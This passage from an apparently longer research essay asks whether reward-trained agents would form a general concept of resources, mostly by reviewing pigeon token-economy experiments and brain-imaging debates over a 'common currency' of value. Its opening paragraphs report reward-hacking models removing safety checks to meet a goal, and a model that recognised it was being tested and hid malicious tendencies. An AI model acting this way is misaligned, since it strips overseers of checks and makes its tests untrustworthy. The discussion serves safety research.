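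OpenAI's test of whether its cheating models would remove safety checks has the same weakness as the first request. In one scenario, the model's objective was to make the software that runs it more efficient. Removing the safety checks served that objective and also left the model freer to act. The cheating models removed them more often, which shows they were more willing to sacrifice oversight for a goal, but not that they wanted the freedom. The language-model agent that sometimes picked up a useless key is a better example, though its habit of picking up keys might not extend to money or permissions.

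Looking inside the model while it acts would help with some of these cases. If the Jacobian lens showed "leverage" as an agent asked for a routine permission, investigators would have good reason to look further. But they couldn't conclude much from the word alone, because an agent might represent the leverage a permission gives in order to decline it.

An agent that leaves spare permissions alone may still want them. Gurnee and colleagues found that their model sometimes recognised that it was being tested, with words such as "fake" and "fictional" appearing on the lens. When they removed those representations, previously hidden malicious tendencies sometimes emerged. A test that offers an agent useless keys, permissions and computing time after a task ends would need to check whether the agent recognises the test, and repeat the offer with that recognition suppressed.

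## Money and tokens in animals and people

The human brain is a network that learns partly from reward, and people group together coins, keys, permissions and room to move as resources. But people also learn the word "resource" from others, and most have handled money since childhood, so their example doesn't show whether reward alone would be enough to produce the concept. Animals are a better test because they learn from reward without language or markets.

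### A light that buys food or water

A reinforcer is anything that makes an animal more likely to repeat what it has just done. Food works without any training, while a light or a coin becomes a reinforcer once it has regularly led to something like food. In 1953, the psychologist B. F. Skinner described generalized reinforcers, which lead to two or more different rewards. *Pigeons' Demand and Preference for Specific and Generalized Conditioned Reinforcers* (Tan and Hackenberg, 2015) lists money and signs of other people's approval among his examples. Skinner expected generalized reinforcers to work better than a signal for a single reward, because the learner will usually want at least one of the things they lead to.

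Suppose an animal wants each of several goods 30% of the time, independently of the others. A token that buys only one good is useful 30% of the time, one that buys either of two goods is useful 1 − 0.7² = 51% of the time, and one that buys any of five is useful 83% of the time. This advantage depends on the animal's wants changing. If it always wanted food and never water, a token that bought both would be no better than one that bought only food.

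Researchers hardly tested this on animals for sixty years. In 1936, Wolfe let chimpanzees choose between yellow poker chips, which they could exchange for water, and black ones, which they could exchange for peanuts. They generally chose the chip for whatever they were short of, but no chip bought both. *Generalized Conditioned Reinforcement with Pigeons in a Token Economy* (DeFulio, Yankelevitz and colleagues, 2014) added one in an experiment with six pigeons. The tokens were small lamps, which a pigeon lit by pecking a key. Green tokens bought food, red tokens bought water, and white tokens bought either. After earning at least one token, the pigeon could peck another key to start an exchange period, when each token bought three seconds of access to grain or 0.8 ml of water. The food and water were at opposite ends of the chamber, 50 cm apart.

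In one experiment, the pigeons were short of water but could eat freely outside the sessions, and they earned each token with one peck. In half of each session they could earn red or white tokens, both of which could be exchanged for water. They earned an average of 3.65 white tokens for every red one, although the ratio for individual birds ranged from 0.35 to 10.04. They exchanged 92% of their white tokens for water, so they hardly used the extra choice those tokens gave them. They may have preferred white partly through practice, because in the other half of the session the alternative was green, white tokens were their only way to get water, and they regularly walked across the chamber to exchange them.

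DeFulio and colleagues then increased the number of pecks needed to earn each token. As one type of token required more pecks, the pigeons switched to another type that they could exchange for what they needed. They exchanged white tokens mainly for water when they were short of water, and almost entirely for food when they were short of food. Hungry pigeons stopped earning single-purpose tokens altogether when each required 25 pecks, but their earning of white tokens fell by a similar amount only when each required many more pecks, in some cases 100.

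The pigeons may have valued white tokens more, but the layout of the sessions could also explain this result. When green tokens required many pecks, a hungry pigeon could always get the same food with a white token that required one peck. When white tokens required many pecks, the only alternative in half of the session was a red token, which could not be exchanged for food, so a hungry pigeon had a reason to peck more for white tokens.

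The pigeons in these experiments were also short of only one good at a time. Tan and Hackenberg tested white tokens with six other pigeons that had to earn all their food and water during the sessions. They raised the price of each token in steps, up to a maximum of 1,500 pecks, and fitted a standard demand curve,

log Q = log Q₀ + k(e^(−αQ₀C) − 1),

where Q is the number of rewards the pigeon earns at price C, Q₀ is the number at the lowest price, k sets the range of the curve, and α measures how sensitive demand is to price. The average α for water tokens was about 3.5 times that for food tokens. White tokens fell in between, at about 1.7 times, though their difference from food tokens wasn't statistically significant.

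The pigeons' choices followed the same order. They preferred food tokens to white ones and white tokens to water ones. When the alternative was a food token, they exchanged most of their white tokens for water, and when it was a water token, they exchanged most of them for food. In a further test, in which the price rose after every reward, the three types did not differ significantly. The white tokens were therefore the most versatile but not the most effective, contrary to what Skinner's argument would suggest, although they needed an extra peck to choose between food and water.

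Tan and Hackenberg describe the demand for white tokens as a composite of the demand for food and for water. On this account, a pigeon needs only a feature for the white light, whose value comes from the food and water it has been exchanged for. Andrade et al. (2017), building on both experiments, still described the study of generalized reinforcement as "in its infancy".

### One object with many uses

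A white token is one kind of object with several uses, like the parcel agent's coin, which pays for a lift ride or a fresh battery. A local feature for coins could represent the value of all those uses. The category "resource" covers many objects that look different, and a learner can master one versatile object without learning to group it with others.

Neither pigeon experiment tested for the category. Such a test would need several different kinds of means, such as a token, an open door and a lever, followed by a new device that had never brought the pigeon a reward, like the pass in the experiment proposed for the parcel agent.

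Animals may also learn less about tokens than their trainers suppose. *Carrion Crows and Azure-Winged Magpies Show No Prosocial Tendencies* describes birds that had learnt to pass tokens to an experimenter for food. When they had no token, they sometimes pushed other objects through the wire mesh, although this never earned them food. The paper suggests that they linked the act of exchanging with food and didn't fully understand that the token stood for food. Researchers have seen similar behaviour in ravens and capuchin monkeys, and have suggested that the animals exchange things for the sake of it.

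This resembles the surplus keys in Keys and Chests, since the animal is still drawn to a means that is no longer useful. It also shows how an animal can extend a habit to new objects without any concept of a resource. The birds treated many objects alike, but the feature those objects shared was fitting through the mesh.

### One scale for food, money and faces

Neuroscientists have looked for a "common currency" in the brain, a single scale for comparing different kinds of goods that is broader than a token. Levy and Glimcher argued for it in 2012. Much of the evidence comes from functional MRI, which tracks changes in blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity. Many of these studies link the common currency to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain.

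Sripada (2026), in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, reviews evidence that activity in this region and in the ventral striatum, a deeper structure, increases with the expected value of what a person is offered. Both respond to food, money, attractive faces and moral outcomes, and their activity predicts which goods people will choose or the rate at which they will trade one for another. For example, *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* cites a study in which activity at the back of the region tracked how much money people would trade for a look at an attractive face. A meta-analysis described in *The role of reinforcement learning and value-based decision-making frameworks* linked several regions to the value of rewards, but only this region was linked to every type of reward when the types were analysed separately.

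Shuster and Levy (2018), in *Common Sense in Choice*, ran a test close to the cross-condition test. People chose between a safe option and a lottery presented either visually or aloud. A classifier trained on brain activity from the visual trials could also decode value from the auditory trials, and vice versa. However, only the format changed, so the result doesn't show that one signal covers different kinds of goods. Visual and auditory brain areas also carried information about value, each only for its own sense, so sense-specific and shared signals can coexist.

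Functional MRI is also limited because each measurement combines the activity of a very large number of neurons. A region could respond to both food and money because it contains separate cells for each, just as a probe can add up separate features for coins and keys. Recordings from single neurons avoid this problem, and critics of the common currency rely heavily on them.

Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, accept that brains can calculate values when they need to, but argue that brains don't usually make choices by doing so. The orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, is where researchers most often report cells that encode value. Tremblay and Schultz (1999) found that cells there responded weakly to a reward when the alternative was better and strongly to the same reward when the alternative was worse. If the cells encoded value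 on a common scale, they should have responded equally both times. Hayden and Niv think the simplest explanation is that the cells signal which option the animal prefers, which means the comparison has already taken place.

Hayden and Niv also point out that most experiments use only a few options. If cells merely encode which option is present, some will happen to fire most for the best option and least for the worst, and will look as if they encode value. Hayden and Niv propose a stricter test. Cells that encode value should respond to two 0.1 ml offers of juice together as they do to a single 0.2 ml offer, even if the animal has never seen that pair. Hayden and Niv knew of no experiment that had tried this.

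A human experiment by Palminteri and colleagues raises a similar doubt about behaviour. Participants learnt which of two rewarding options was better and which of two punishing options was less bad. When they then had to choose between the worse rewarding option and the better punishing one, they tended to choose the punishing one. Comparing values would have led them to the rewarding option, so they may have learnt only which option to pick in each pair.

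Hayden and Niv suggest that brains often directly learn what to do, as some reinforcement learning algorithms do. If four actions produce 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice, such an algorithm might learn to always take the third action and give the other three a weight of zero. Its weights would no longer show that the fourth action is just as good, or that the second is better than the first.

Sripada replies that even this algorithm uses a common currency while it learns, because it strengthens or weakens actions according to their total reward across all kinds of reward. The agent doesn't have to use the currency when it acts. Sripada makes a similar argument about rules of thumb, such as comparing two flats on price alone. A person following this rule doesn't calculate each flat's overall value, but may have learnt the rule because it usually led to good choices with little effort.

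This may support the idea of a common currency, but it lends little support to the idea of a shared feature. Every network trained on reward has a common currency in Sripada's sense, because its reward is a single number. That includes the list network, which has separate weights for the key and the coin.

Studies that interfere with the orbitofrontal cortex haven't settled whether it plays a causal role in economic choice. *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* (Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa, 2022) supports a causal role, while *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* reports no effect from inactivating one part of the area. According to *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making*, electrically stimulating the orbitofrontal cortex can bias choices, but experiments that damaged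 or inactivated it have given conflicting results. Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021), in *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values*, note that animals don't need the area for simple choices between things whose value they have experienced directly.

### Comparing goods without grouping them

Even if the defenders are right about the common scale, it would not be a concept of resources. Suppose a person values a dinner and a banknote equally. Activity that tracks value should be the same for both, but a feature for resources should respond more to the banknote, because its owner can still decide what to buy. An attractive face also ranks on the common scale, although looking at it doesn't help anyone get anything else. Imaging studies that vary only how much people like things therefore can't distinguish a representation of resources from one of expected reward, and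 the same confound can mislead a probe.

Sripada's theoretical argument for a common scale has the same limit. Without a common scale, a brain would have to learn how to trade each good against every other, which for 100 goods means learning 4,950 pairs instead of 100 values. This is a good reason to expect a versatile learner to estimate value, but each of the 100 values could still come from a separate local feature.

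The research on animals and people therefore gives limited support to either side. The pigeon experiments show that an animal without language can learn to value something with several uses and to spend it according to what it needs. This makes it more plausible that value learnt from reward could attach to a broad feature, if the learner had one. But local features can account for everything the pigeons did, as the sceptics would expect. The experiments give almost no support to the middle position, with a few groups of resources, because none of them tested whether learning about one kind of means carries over to some kinds more easily than to others.

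A versatile token is useful to an animal because hunger and thirst rise and fall during the day. A parcel agent that always earns its reward from deliveries is more like a pigeon that is always hungry. An agent that has to prepare for unknown tasks is a closer match to an ordinary animal, because its needs also change. Unlike artificial networks, brains also have a long evolutionary history, so even a clear shared feature in a pigeon's brain might come more from its ancestors' lives than from its own training.

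The people in the imaging studies also had language and a lifetime of using money. If a scanner did reveal a feature for resources in their brains, it would be little evidence that an agent that starts from random weights and learns only from reward would form one too. It would be more relevant to a language model, which learns from human text before it trains on reward.
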